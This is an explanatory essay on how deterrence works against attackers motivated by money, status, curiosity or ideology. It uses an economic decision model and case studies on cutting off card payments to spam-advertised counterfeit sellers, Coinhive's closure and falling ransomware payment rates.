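# What Deters Attackers Who Want Money, Status, Knowledge or Political Change

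## How an attacker decides, and what the four motives change

Deterrence means discouraging an attack before anyone attempts it. In computer security, ordinary crime and terrorism, defenders try to deter attacks by making them harder, less rewarding or more dangerous. How well this works depends on what the attacker wants. A thief gives up on a safe if opening it takes more effort and risk than the contents are worth, while someone who wants to impress other safe-breakers may prefer that safe because it is hard to open. Developers of AI models now face the same problem when they judge which safeguards would discourage someone who wants a model's help in killing many people.

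### The four motives

Most attackers have at least one of four motives: profit, status, curiosity and ideology. A ransomware gang locks a company's files and sells the key for profit. A defacer, an intruder who replaces the content of other people's websites, seeks status when he hacks many sites to earn a reputation as the best. A hobbyist who studies a game console's security to learn how it works acts from curiosity. Ideology covers political and religious causes. WordDisk's *Knowing the motive is key to stopping hackers* describes how, in January 2020, hackers who claimed ties to Iran put pro-Iranian messages and a picture of a bloodied President Trump on a US government library site. Many attackers have more than one of these motives.

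A state is a type of attacker, and it has no motive unique to it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly compilation of security incidents from almost a hundred contributors, records who attacked separately from why, and the same type of attacker can have different motives. In the 2025 edition, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, espionage was a motive in 74% of the incidents involving state-sponsored actors and money was a motive in 28%. North Korea is the clearest example of a state seeking money. Its IT workers take remote jobs abroad under stolen identities, and the vast majority of the activity that Verizon reviewed served to raise funds through their salaries. Espionage is usually a way to get information for a political purpose, so most state spying fits loosely under ideology.

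In *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, written for the chip maker Intel, Casey (2015) distinguishes an organisation's motive from that of the individual attacker inside it, who often works for pay. According to Casey, the organisation's motive determines the target, while the individual's motive shapes the harmful act that defenders face.

Some lists have more than four motives. Counterintelligence agencies use the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise (a hold over someone caught misbehaving) and ego. O'Reilly's *Motives of Attackers* gives Max Kilger's adaptation for computer attackers, MEECES: money, ego, entertainment, cause, entrance to a social group, and status. Kilger's six fit fairly easily into our four, since ego, entrance and status all concern standing, and entertainment is close to curiosity. Casey's list is harder to fit. His team began with four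 elements, found them too few and ended with ten, including accident, coercion and disgruntlement. Accidents involve no decision, so there is nothing to deter. A coerced attacker does decide, but he weighs the attack against whatever his blackmailer threatens. A disgruntled employee resembles an ideologue, but his grievance is against one company, and no other target will satisfy him.

Intel left motive out of its first classification of attackers, in 2007, because its analysts thought attacks for fame and attacks for money called for the same defence. They changed their minds when they tried to use the classification for planning. Casey notes that a criminal gang takes what it can turn into cash, whereas a notoriety seeker ignores anything the public cannot see.

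### The decision rule

On the simplest economic account, an attacker goes ahead if

*pB* + *V* − *C* − *qS* > *A*

Here *p* is his perceived chance of success and *B* is the payoff if he succeeds. *V* is the value of the attempt itself, which he gets even if he fails. *C* is the money, time and skill the attack requires. *q* is his perceived chance of being caught, and *S* is the harm that punishment would do him. *A* is the value of his best alternative, lawful or not. The left-hand side is his margin, which is what he expects to gain from the attack minus what he expects to lose. Because *p* and *q* are beliefs, a strong defence that attackers don't know about won't deter them, though it may well defeat the attack.

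The rule goes back to the Chicago economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders, on this view, need no special psychology, because they differ from other people in their benefits and costs. With *q* for the chance of conviction and *S* for the punishment, Becker's expected utility from an offence is

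*qU*(*Y* − *S*) + (1 − *q*)*U*(*Y*)

where *U* turns income into satisfaction and *Y* is the income from the offence, which Becker defines as "monetary plus psychic". If every unit of loss hurts equally, the expression shrinks to *Y* − *qS*. Split *Y* into *pB* + *V* − *C*, set the result against *A*, and the rule above follows.

That shortcut ignores the attacker's attitude to risk. Under the simplified rule, doubling the chance of being caught deters exactly as much as doubling the sentence. Judges have long believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and Becker showed that this belief implies that offenders, on balance, like risk. Two early studies he cites, which used US state data on seven serious crimes, usually found that certainty had the larger effect. Hackers are unlikely to be punished. *The Economics of Hacking* (Hui and Zhou, 2020), a review of the research,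 cites an estimate by the head of the FBI's cyber division that only about 10% of security incidents are reported to the authorities, and a report is only the first step towards a prosecution.

Hui and Zhou apply Becker's comparison to hackers and find that it still organises most of the evidence. It is harder to apply to offenders who want fun or fame, because economists know how to handle gains in money but earlier research offers little systematic guidance on these other gains. The formula can cover them if *V* and *B* include fun and fame, but then anyone can explain any attack afterwards by saying that the attacker must have enjoyed it a great deal. The rule has content only where somebody can estimate the terms beforehand, or where one term changes and behaviour moves in the direction the rule predicts. It requires only that fewer people attack when attacking gets worse for them. Attackers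 need not work out the terms themselves, and Becker rejected the assumption that people have perfect knowledge and calculate instantly.

The cost *C* may be per campaign or per victim. A phishing message costs hardly more to send to ten thousand people than to one, while a break-in at a chosen company takes fresh work each time. A small added cost per victim can therefore make a mass attack not worth running but have little effect on a targeted one. AI models are also lowering *C*, so far mostly for known methods. Verizon examined AI-assisted malware work using data from the AI developer Anthropic, and less than 2.5% of that work involved uncommon techniques.

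The evidence on *A* is limited. Hackers tend to have more education than burglars, and Hui and Zhou expect skilled jobs to draw them away from hacking better than marginal jobs. Hui and Zhou found studies that link labour markets to attacks, but those studies establish only correlation. They also trace attacks to computers, which a hacker in another country may control.

### A worked example

Suppose a defender upgrades a system, raising the cost of an attack, *C*, from 10 to 40 in arbitrary units and cutting the chance of success, *p*, from 0.5 to 0.2. Expected punishment, *qS*, and the best alternative, *A*, both stay at 5. An attacker therefore continues only while his margin exceeds 5.

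| Attacker | *B* | *V* | Margin before | Margin after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit seeker | 60 | 0 | 15 | −33 | stops |
| Curious attacker | 10 | 30 | 20 | −13 | stops |
| Status seeker | 60, rising to 300 | 0 | 15 | 15 | continues |
| Ideologue | 1,000 | 0 | 485 | 155 | continues |

The profit seeker is easy to deter. Either half of the upgrade would have stopped him. The higher cost alone reduces his margin to −15, and the lower chance of success alone reduces it to −3. Punishment could also have deterred him, since tripling *qS* from 5 to 15 would have left him no better off attacking than taking his alternative.

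The upgrade stops the curious attacker by raising his cost. The lower chance of success alone would reduce his margin only from 20 to 17, because most of what he wants comes from trying. This assumes that a harder puzzle is no more fun than an easy one; if the upgrade also raised *V* from 30 to above 48, he would still attack. A lawful outlet, such as permission to tinker, would have been a cheaper way to stop him. If it were worth 25 to him, he would have preferred it to attacking even without the upgrade, when his margin was 20.

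The status seeker continues because his peers reward him more for defeating a defence that has beaten others. With a payoff of 300 and a one-in-five chance of success, his expected gain after the higher cost is the same as before the upgrade. He would quit if the new payoff were 250 or less, so the result depends on how much more his peers admire a successful attack on a harder target. *The Economics of Computer Hacking* (Leeson and Coyne, 2005) analyses fame-driven and profit-driven hackers as separate markets. In Hui and Zhou's summary of the argument, the number of attacks in the market for fame depends partly on how the hacking community responds to them.

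The ideologue loses the most in absolute terms, 330 units, but still expects a large gain from attacking. Nearly all of the loss, 300 units, comes from the lower chance of success; the extra cost hardly matters to someone with so much at stake. To stop him through punishment alone, the defender would have to raise *qS* from 5 to 155, a thirty-one-fold increase, and a man who expects to die in the attack may not count punishment at all. He gives up this attack only if an alternative is worth more than 155 to him, and that alternative may be an attack with another weapon.

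### Denial, punishment, prevention and displacement

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail or too expensive to be worth trying, so it works through *p* and *C*. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards and works through *q* and *S*. Prevention means stopping an attack that someone still attempts. If the ideologue in the example judges his chances correctly, the upgraded system defeats four in five of his attempts but deters none. A defender who counts only successful attacks will see a large improvement and may credit it to deterrence, even though the attacker is as determined as ever and needs to succeed only once.

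Displacement is a blocked attacker's move to another target, method or weapon. In the rule, it affects *A*, because the best alternative to one attack is often another. A hijacker who expects a search at the airport might take hostages somewhere else. Hui and Zhou describe an earlier study that found little evidence that a country's own enforcement reduces attacks inside it, and signs that US law led hackers to launch attacks from other countries. International enforcement had better results. Attacks that flood a site with traffic fell by at least 11.8% in countries that joined the Convention on Cybercrime and committed themselves to helping each other. The researchers found no such fall in countries that joined but held back on cooperation.

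The terms also affect one another. A later paper, *Cybercrime and Punishment*, builds on Becker's model by adding a victim who invests in security. It assumes that only a thwarted attack can leave enough evidence to convict. Under these assumptions, heavier penalties lead criminals to put more effort into each attack, which makes success more likely. Past a certain level, heavier penalties also lead victims to spend less on protection. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that raising *S* will leave everything else unchanged.

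Some criminologists prefer to work on the setting of a crime rather than the offender's mind. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, recommend doing this for computer crime by raising the effort and risk that a would-be offender perceives, lowering the reward, and removing provocations and excuses. They point out that the justice system loses offenders at every stage from report to conviction, so punishment alone is not enough. Defenders can use this method without knowing who will attack. But it assumes that more effort puts people off, which is not true of the status seeker in the example.

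### How researchers measure motives

The most direct way to learn attackers' motives is to ask them. Hui and Zhou report a 2002 survey of more than 200 hackers in which 36% said they hacked to advance network, software and computer capabilities and 34% to solve puzzles or challenges. Only 4% gave making money as their main motive. People who agree to such a survey may differ from those who refuse, and some may claim curiosity because it sounds better than theft. Hui and Zhou suggest randomised response, in which a private random draw decides which of two opposite statements the respondent answers, so that no single answer incriminates anyone. This protects people who answer honestly, but the survey would still miss criminals who don't take part.

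Defacement archives offer much larger samples. On the website Zone-H, defacers report their own work and choose a reason from a menu, and administrators check that the defacement took place. Holt, Chermak and Freilich, in *An Assessment of Web Defacements against Government and Military Domains*, examined 9,712 attacks on US government sites from 2012 to 2016. Even on these targets, where one might expect politics to dominate, defacers chose fun in 36.4% of cases and the wish to be the best defacer in 16.5%, compared with 8.8% for politics and 3.9% for patriotism. On 949 military sites, the share for fun was 50.9%.

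The data on motives are also weak. Attackers choose one reason from a menu of seven, so mixed motives aren't recorded, and money isn't an option. The attacker gave no reason in 24.1% of the government cases and 17.8% of the military ones. Nobody can verify the reasons that attackers did give, and an archive where they boast about their attacks will attract people who like an audience. The percentages also count attacks rather than attackers, so prolific defacers have more influence on the results. The Dutch site ccinfo.nl describes research on 66,553 hackers who reported 2.7 million defacements, an average of about 41 each.

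There is some evidence that the answers are still informative. Van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt (2020), in *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks*, used 138,361 defacements of Dutch sites to test whether stated motives were related to the kinds of target chosen. The results only partly supported routine activity theory, which holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian in the same place at the same time. But choice of target did vary with stated motive, which we would not expect if defacers picked reasons from the menu at random.

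Researchers also read what hackers write to one another. Hui and Zhou describe a study of Usenet discussion groups, which found that attackers who choose their victims care whether a target is tangible and iconic and whether attacking it serves as a reprisal. Such posts are less guarded than survey answers, but hackers write them to impress their peers, and what they write is a poor guide to what they do. On Hackforums, a large hacking forum, a 1% rise in discussion of traffic-flooding attacks was associated with a fall of 0.032% to 0.122% in the attacks, perhaps because defenders read the posts too.

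Incident reports, which start from the damage, show financial motives far more often than the survey's 4%. Financial gain was a motive in 88% of breaches in the 2026 Verizon data and espionage in 13%, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security firm's summary. Ideology reached only 2% in education. The survey and the Verizon data in a sense describe different people, because Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data. A defacement that leaks nothing does not count, which excludes many of the people who attack for fun or for a cause. The motive figures cover 18,175 of more than 22,000 breaches, since Verizon leaves out those with unknown motives. Verizon also cautions that very common kinds of attack, especially ransomware, may be overrepresented. The data do not include failed or undetected attacks.

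No survey, archive or forum reliably identifies people who considered an attack and decided against it. Evidence of deterrence therefore has to come mostly from comparing what attackers did before and after a change in the risk, effort or expense of attacking, and from checking where they went next.

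## Counterfeit medicines and software: cutting off card payments

People who advertise counterfeit medicines and pirated software by spam want little besides money, so the value of the attempt itself, *V*, is close to zero. If profit seekers stop when their margin disappears, we should see that in this trade. Researchers have measured what the spam earned and what happened when somebody interfered with the payments.

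### How a sale worked

From about 2005, independent advertisers and sellers divided the work between them. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps. An advertiser, known as an affiliate, used spam or manipulated search results to bring a customer to a shop site. An affiliate program, the business that sold the goods, ran the checkout page and sent the customer's card number to its merchant bank, where it held an account for card sales. The merchant bank used the Visa or MasterCard network to ask the card's issuing bank to approve the charge. The program then supplied the goods, handled customer service and paid the affiliate a commission through a separate service such as WebMoney. The usual commission was 40% of the sale for medicines and slightly more for software.

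The affiliate therefore paid to find customers, and the program paid to collect their money. Both depended on card payments, which brought in over 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy.

### What the spam earned

In spring 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to their own copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Over 26 days, Storm's operators sent about 347.6 million pharmacy messages through the part of the network the researchers were observing. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. The researchers took no payments, so some of these sales might have fallen through.

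An affiliate on a 40% commission would have earned $39 on each of the 28 sales, or $1,093 in total. Spam services charged a little under $80 to deliver a million messages, so hiring one for a campaign of this size would have cost nearly $28,000. To break even at that price, the affiliate would have needed about 710 sales, or one for every 490,000 messages, but the campaign produced one for every 12.4 million. With 28 sales, he would have broken even if delivery had cost $3.14 per million messages, about a twenty-fifth of the going rate.

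Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so it was presumably profitable for someone. Most likely, Storm's operators were sending the spam for their own profit and paid only to maintain their network. The observed computers made up roughly 1.5% of the network, which implies total sales of about $7,000 a day and a commission of about $2,800. These estimates rest on 28 orders in one campaign, and other campaigns may have done much better or worse. But even with twice as many orders, someone who hired a spam service would have fallen far short of covering the costs.

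So the margin was probably thin, and failed payments could turn a profit into a loss. Suppose a spammer spends $2 per million messages to deliver them through his own network, or $695 for the campaign. He makes a profit of $398 if all 28 payments go through and loses money if fewer than 18 do. A better spam filter also reduces his sales, but each mail provider has to install its own, and he can send more messages to customers of other providers. When a program loses its bank, however, all of its affiliates lose their sales at once.

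### Why banks were the weak point

A seller can replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank is much harder. In 2011, McCoy and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of spam e-mails for medicines, replica luxury goods and software. Few banks wanted such customers, because the seller's bank is liable when buyers dispute a charge and the seller has disappeared. Those that accepted them might charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover later disputes.

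A program that lost its bank could lose this money, in many cases more than $1 million, and might spend weeks finding another bank. The reported profit for this kind of program is about 16% of revenue. If all of a program's sales went through one bank, losing 10% of three to six months' revenue would wipe out roughly two to four months' profit, not counting any sales missed while it looked for a replacement.

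Trademark owners could cheaply cut off a counterfeit site's card payments. They bought something from the site for a few tens of dollars, traced the payment to the merchant bank and complained to the card network. Under rules that Visa tightened in June 2011, the network could fine the bank and, as a last resort, stop it from offering merchant accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Nobody had to identify or arrest the seller. Although the threat of punishment fell on the bank, the seller faced deterrence by denial because he could no longer count on getting paid.

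### What happened after a complaint

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programs for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They tried to place 676 orders, and 429 succeeded. Card issuers told them which merchant account had taken each payment, and they also obtained the dates of many complaints. For each account that fell out of use, they checked what happened to their next order from the same program. Of these, 48 had been the subject of a complaint and 185 had not.

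| Accounts that fell out of use | Number | Next order paid at same bank | Next order paid at another bank | Next order failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. Across both products, 69% of next orders went through another bank after a complaint, compared with about 45% without one. Whether complaints stopped sellers from taking payments at all is much less clear. Payment failures rose only from 18% to 21%, and the whole rise came from software, where there were 6 failures among 16 accounts after a complaint. If complaints had no effect on failures, six or more would occur by chance about one time in nine. For medicines, failures were slightly less common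 after a complaint.

A failed order is also an imperfect sign that a seller can't take payments. Some programs had learned to recognise undercover buyers and may have turned the researchers away while still serving real customers. And the table leaves out the money and time that programs lost by moving, which made up much of the damage.

The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011, Microsoft began to complain about the accounts of every major program selling counterfeit software. One, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's label for its pirated software). A week later, the same person reported that all such programs had closed. That was exaggerated, but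 the researchers later estimated that 90% had closed.

Microsoft may not deserve all the credit. Early in the study, just four banks processed the orders from 13 software programs. One of them, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis at about the time the complaints began, so some sellers would have needed a new bank anyway.

### Why drug sellers lasted longer

The main difference was how thoroughly the trademark owners pursued each trade. Microsoft went after all the software programs and complained again whenever one opened a new account. A bank that accepted a software seller could expect trouble almost immediately, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to take one on. Complaints about medicines were patchier, and the trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable, so its sellers could better afford to lose an account and start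 again.

Drug sellers also found ways to protect their accounts, but most of these reduced their sales. To keep out undercover buyers, 14 programs telephoned customers to confirm orders, though some had done this as early as 2010, before the main wave of complaints. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence, a credit card or a prescription. After one program, RxPayouts, began requiring photo identification from new customers, an affiliate complained on a forum that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. At that rate, the Storm campaign would have broken even only if delivery had cost 31 cents per million messages instead of $3.14. Affiliates who complain are probably those who lost most, so 10% is unlikely to be typical. Some programs accepted orders only from existing customers, which would lose them 70% of their sales if repeat orders made up 30%, as they can in this trade.

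Sellers also tried to get around the complaints procedure. Only a trademark owner could complain about counterfeits of its brand, so some sellers replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil citrate, a name that fewer customers recognise. Others used false business codes. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the drug payments had the correct one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for closer scrutiny, almost half of payments over eight months carried a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries, and in the last two months the share was closer to 70%. False coding let sellers keep taking payments, but it broke the card networks' rules, and many banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without waiting for a trademark owner to complain.

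Sellers also tried other ways to collect money, including Western Union, bank transfers and cash on delivery. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that, by all accounts, the software sellers' attempts failed.

Some drug programs survived, but Cashadmin shut down, telling its affiliates that processing orders cost more than the orders brought in. Its stated reason is very direct evidence for the decision rule.

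### Leaving crime or changing product

When a program closes, the best alternative for the people behind it may be another crime. Two programs that sold counterfeit software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. When GlavMed, a large drug program, suspended orders in June 2012, it urged its affiliates to send their customers to other shops in the meantime. An affiliate who controls thousands of hijacked computers can use them to advertise almost anything. McCoy and colleagues tracked programs and bank accounts, so their data cannot show how many affiliates took lawful jobs.

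Whether an attacker moves on depends on his average return, because someone who attacks a large number of people usually can't tell in advance which of them are easy targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the value of a mass attack as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and developing the exploit

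An attack can lose money even when some victims would be very profitable. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these chances are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. With $100 in the account, the attacker earns $100 for every million people he investigates, and if a hundred rivals have the same idea, his average share is about $1. People with terrible passwords escape because there are too few of them to make the attack worth running.

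An attack that would make money may also go unused because another one makes more. Researchers found a way to use a stolen European chip card in a shop without its PIN. Criminals had little need for it, since European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection. A defender who saw no such attacks might have concluded that the PIN system was deterring thieves, when they were using American cards instead.

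Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, point out that attacks can fall either because the defence made them too expensive or because they became unprofitable for an unrelated reason, such as a lack of buyers for what the attacker steals. A defender cannot always tell which has happened by counting attacks. The difference matters because removing the defence is harmless if the attacks became unprofitable for other reasons, but may bring them back if the defence was responsible.

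### The end of Coinhive

The reward for attackers who used Coinhive fell without defenders having to do anything. The company Coinhive launched a short program in 2017 that website owners could add to their pages to earn money. It used each visitor's processor for the calculations that produce new units of Monero, a cryptocurrency, and Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds. Attackers soon planted the program on other people's sites, a practice known as cryptojacking.

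When Coinhive announced in February 2019 that it would close, it said that mining in browsers was no longer economically viable. It blamed a fall of more than 85% in Monero's price within a year and a drop of over 50% in its users' mining output after a change to the currency's software (The Hacker News, 2019). Many criminals had already left after Coinhive changed its system so that it no longer profited from hacked sites. They were still mining, and the security researcher Troy Mursch told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that most of them had moved to services with much lower fees.

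In *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020) revisited 2,770 sites that an earlier team had caught mining. About eight months after Coinhive closed, only 24 were still mining. This 99% drop overstates how many attackers gave up. In a sample of 500 of these sites that the researchers checked by hand, 58 were still trying to contact Coinhive's dead servers, so whoever put the program there had not decided to stop. Another 92 had gone offline, and some of those would have disappeared even if Coinhive had stayed open.

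The 24 remaining sites used eight different mining programs, and a search for these programs found 632 sites. Browser mining had still shrunk a great deal, since more than 30,000 sites had contained Coinhive's program in November 2017. The search would miss sites that used other mining programs. It would also miss attackers who had switched to installing programs on the victim's own computer, a method that *SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking malware, also describes.

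For website owners who had added the miner themselves, the best alternative was often advertising, which is legal. Varlioglu and colleagues cite research showing that mining earned more than advertising only if a visitor stayed on the page for longer than about five and a half minutes, which may explain why they found miners mostly on free film sites. Most other sites could make more from advertisements. An intruder on a hacked site could also steal data or, if he thought the victim would pay, demand a ransom.

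Profit seekers who leave because an attack no longer pays may return when its costs fall. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will lower the cost of attacks that used to need too much human work per victim, such as searching stolen e-mail for blackmail material. In one experiment, they searched half a million e-mails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300, while a language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer false alarms. They calculated that the model was the better choice for a thief if each password was worth more than 40 cents. The price of running a model was also falling quickly. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was more precise at this task than the original GPT-4 had been at its launch, at a hundredth of the price.

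## Ransomware: fewer victims pay, yet attacks rise

Most sellers of counterfeit software closed, at least for a while, when they could no longer take card payments. Ransomware gangs have also found it harder to get paid, but they keep attacking more organisations. In 2025, the share of victims who paid fell to what may be a record low, while the number of victims the gangs claimed to have attacked rose by half. This rise needs an explanation if profit seekers leave when their margin shrinks.

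### Who does the work and who bears the costs

A decade ago, a ransomware gang wrote its own program, carried out the attacks and negotiated with the victims, according to *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) by Coveware, a company that handles ransomware cases for victims. Many gangs now divide the work. An access broker gets into a company's network and sells the way in. An affiliate buys that access or finds his own, then copies the company's data and often locks its files. An operator supplies the locking program and runs a leak site where the gang threatens to publish stolen data. The operator takes a cut of the ransom, and the affiliate keeps most of it.

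When a victim refuses to pay, the broker who sold the access keeps his money, but the affiliate has wasted his work and the money he spent on that access. The operator loses his cut and still has to pay for web hosting, data storage and people to harass victims by telephone.

Brokers sell access to companies' networks cheaply. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) estimates that they received at least $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms. The security firm Darkweb IQ, cited in the same report, found that the average price of access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, although full control of a large company's network still costs far more. If an affiliate keeps 70% of each ransom, and the ransom is the 2025 median of $59,556, he earns about $41,700 from each victim who pays.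 That would buy access to about 95 companies at the average price, so his main investment is probably his own time.

### How many victims pay

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that gangs received about $820 million in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, while the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Gangs named 50% more victims on leak sites. Chainalysis puts the share of ransoms paid at 28% in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figures as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025.

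Coveware counts its own clients instead. On average, 77% of them paid in 2019 and 24% in 2025, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* by Veeam, the software company that owns Coveware. The rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 and 20% in the fourth. It rose to 23% in early 2026, then fell to a new low of 19% in the second quarter, according to Veeam's second-quarter edition (2026). It rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, when nearly 80% of cases still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

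The two series use different denominators. Chainalysis can see payments but not attacks, so it needs an outside count of victims. It appears to divide the payments it traces by the number of victims listed on leak sites. But gangs use these sites mainly to pressure victims who haven't paid, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear there. The result is then closer to a ratio of payers to refusers than to a share of all victims. If every listed victim refused, 63.8 payments per 100 listings would mean 63.8 payers among 163.8 victims, or 39%.

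| Year | Chainalysis | Chainalysis, if all listed victims refused | Coveware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 78.9% | 44% | 41% |
| 2023 | 72.2% | 42% | 37% |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 39% | 30% |
| 2025 | 28.8% | 22% | 24% |

This adjustment relies on a guess about the method, and some listed victims do pay. Still, it brings the two series within nine percentage points of each other in every year and suggests the share of victims who paid fell less sharply in 2025 than Chainalysis's rate indicates.

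Most quarterly changes in Coveware's payment rate are too small to mean much. The percentages by industry in Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* are consistent with a total of 111 cases in the last quarter of 2025, about 22 of which would have ended in payment. With so few cases, chance can easily move the rate by four points between quarters. Chance can't explain a fall from 77% to 24%, though a change in the kinds of victims who hire Coveware might explain some of it. Veeam cautions that these cases are not a representative sample.

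Other firms' figures are less consistent. The share of the consultancy S-RM's clients that paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). The share at the security firm GuidePoint fell from 50% to just under 21% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports only 18 cases at the start of that period and 29 at the end, which means about nine clients paid at first and six later.

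Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, close to Sophos' four-year average. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, so if nobody else paid, about 27% of all victims did. Part of the long fall in payment rates in other data series may therefore come from attacks that encrypt nothing, rather than from victims with encrypted data becoming more willing to refuse.

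These companies also have a commercial interest in their explanations. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and it partly credits police action for lower payments. Coveware sells help with responding to attacks. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and blames missing or failed backups for two-thirds of decisions to pay. The explanations may well be right, but they are less reliable than the companies' counts.

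### What an attack earns

If gangs claimed 5,000 victims in 2024 and 7,500 in 2025, revenue per claimed attack would have fallen 39%, from $178,400 to about $109,300. The percentage would be the same for any starting number, as long as claimed victims rose by the same 50%.

The true fall was probably smaller. Chainalysis first estimated 2024 revenue at $813 million, then raised the figure as it traced more payments. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. At $900 million, revenue per claimed attack would have fallen by 33%.

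The 50% rise in attacks is also uncertain. Some gangs repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites. When more victims refuse to pay, more of them appear on leak sites, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If all listed victims refused to pay, the Chainalysis rates imply that attacks rose by only 18%, while Coveware's rates imply 38%. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell saw a 45% rise, although an insurer's count also depends on how many customers it has. If attacks rose by only 18% and revenue was $900 million, revenue per attack would still have fallen by 14%.

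The median payment rose nearly fivefold, but the average probably rose much less. If the number of payments equals listings multiplied by the payment rate, it fell by 32%, and the average payment rose by only 36%. Most likely, many small payments disappeared from the data, either because small victims stopped paying or because Chainalysis has yet to trace them. A few huge ransoms would instead have raised the average much more than the median. That happened in Coveware's data in the second quarter of 2026, when the average payment rose by 176% to $1.9 million, partly because of large payments by law firms, while the median halved. Coveware's data cover only about 20 payments a quarter, so even the median can vary widely.

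### Why gangs keep attacking

An attacker's margin can shrink a lot and still exceed the value of his best alternative, *A*. Average revenue may also fall because gangs are adding attacks on smaller companies. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports that affiliates get their best returns from smaller victims, who are cheap to attack and likely to pay a modest ransom. Organisations with 11 to 1,000 employees accounted for two-thirds of cases. An extra attack that earns less than the average lowers the average, but is still worth making if it earns more than it costs.

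The gang CL0P shows that attackers can still earn well when a smaller share of victims pays. It buys or finds a flaw in widely used business software, copies data from as many of the software's users as possible and threatens to publish it. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of more than 100 victims paid after its 2021 campaign, and close to 20% of 100 to 150 victims after a campaign in March 2023. In its next campaign, which exploited the file-transfer program MOVEit, only about 2.5% paid. But CL0P had 2,000 to 3,000 victims, so about 50 to 75 paid, probably more than in either earlier campaign. Its returns seem to have collapsed only in 2024, when Coveware recorded no payments. CL0P nevertheless ran another campaign in 2025, against users of an Oracle product, and did badly again. It may have expected better results because the stolen data were more sensitive.

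Stealing data without encrypting it lowers the cost of an attack, *C*, compared with a full ransomware attack, which helps explain why gangs persist with it. It also lowers the chance of payment, *p*, because a company can test a decryption key but can't verify that stolen data has been deleted. When police broke into the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that victims had paid the gang to delete. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients who had suffered data theft alone paid. For now, low payment rates partly reflect the attackers' choice of method, but Coveware expects some gangs to return to encryption.

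New gangs also keep appearing. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Check Point counted 117 active gangs in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 a quarter earlier. Forty-two of them had never claimed a victim before. The ten largest gangs accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. Some of the new names surely belong to experienced criminals, so the count overstates the number of newcomers. But a small group can now do a lot of damage. According to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), leaked chats revealed a core team of about nine people behind The Gentlemen, one of the largest gangs. The team used AI-assisted tools and relied on a wider network of affiliates.

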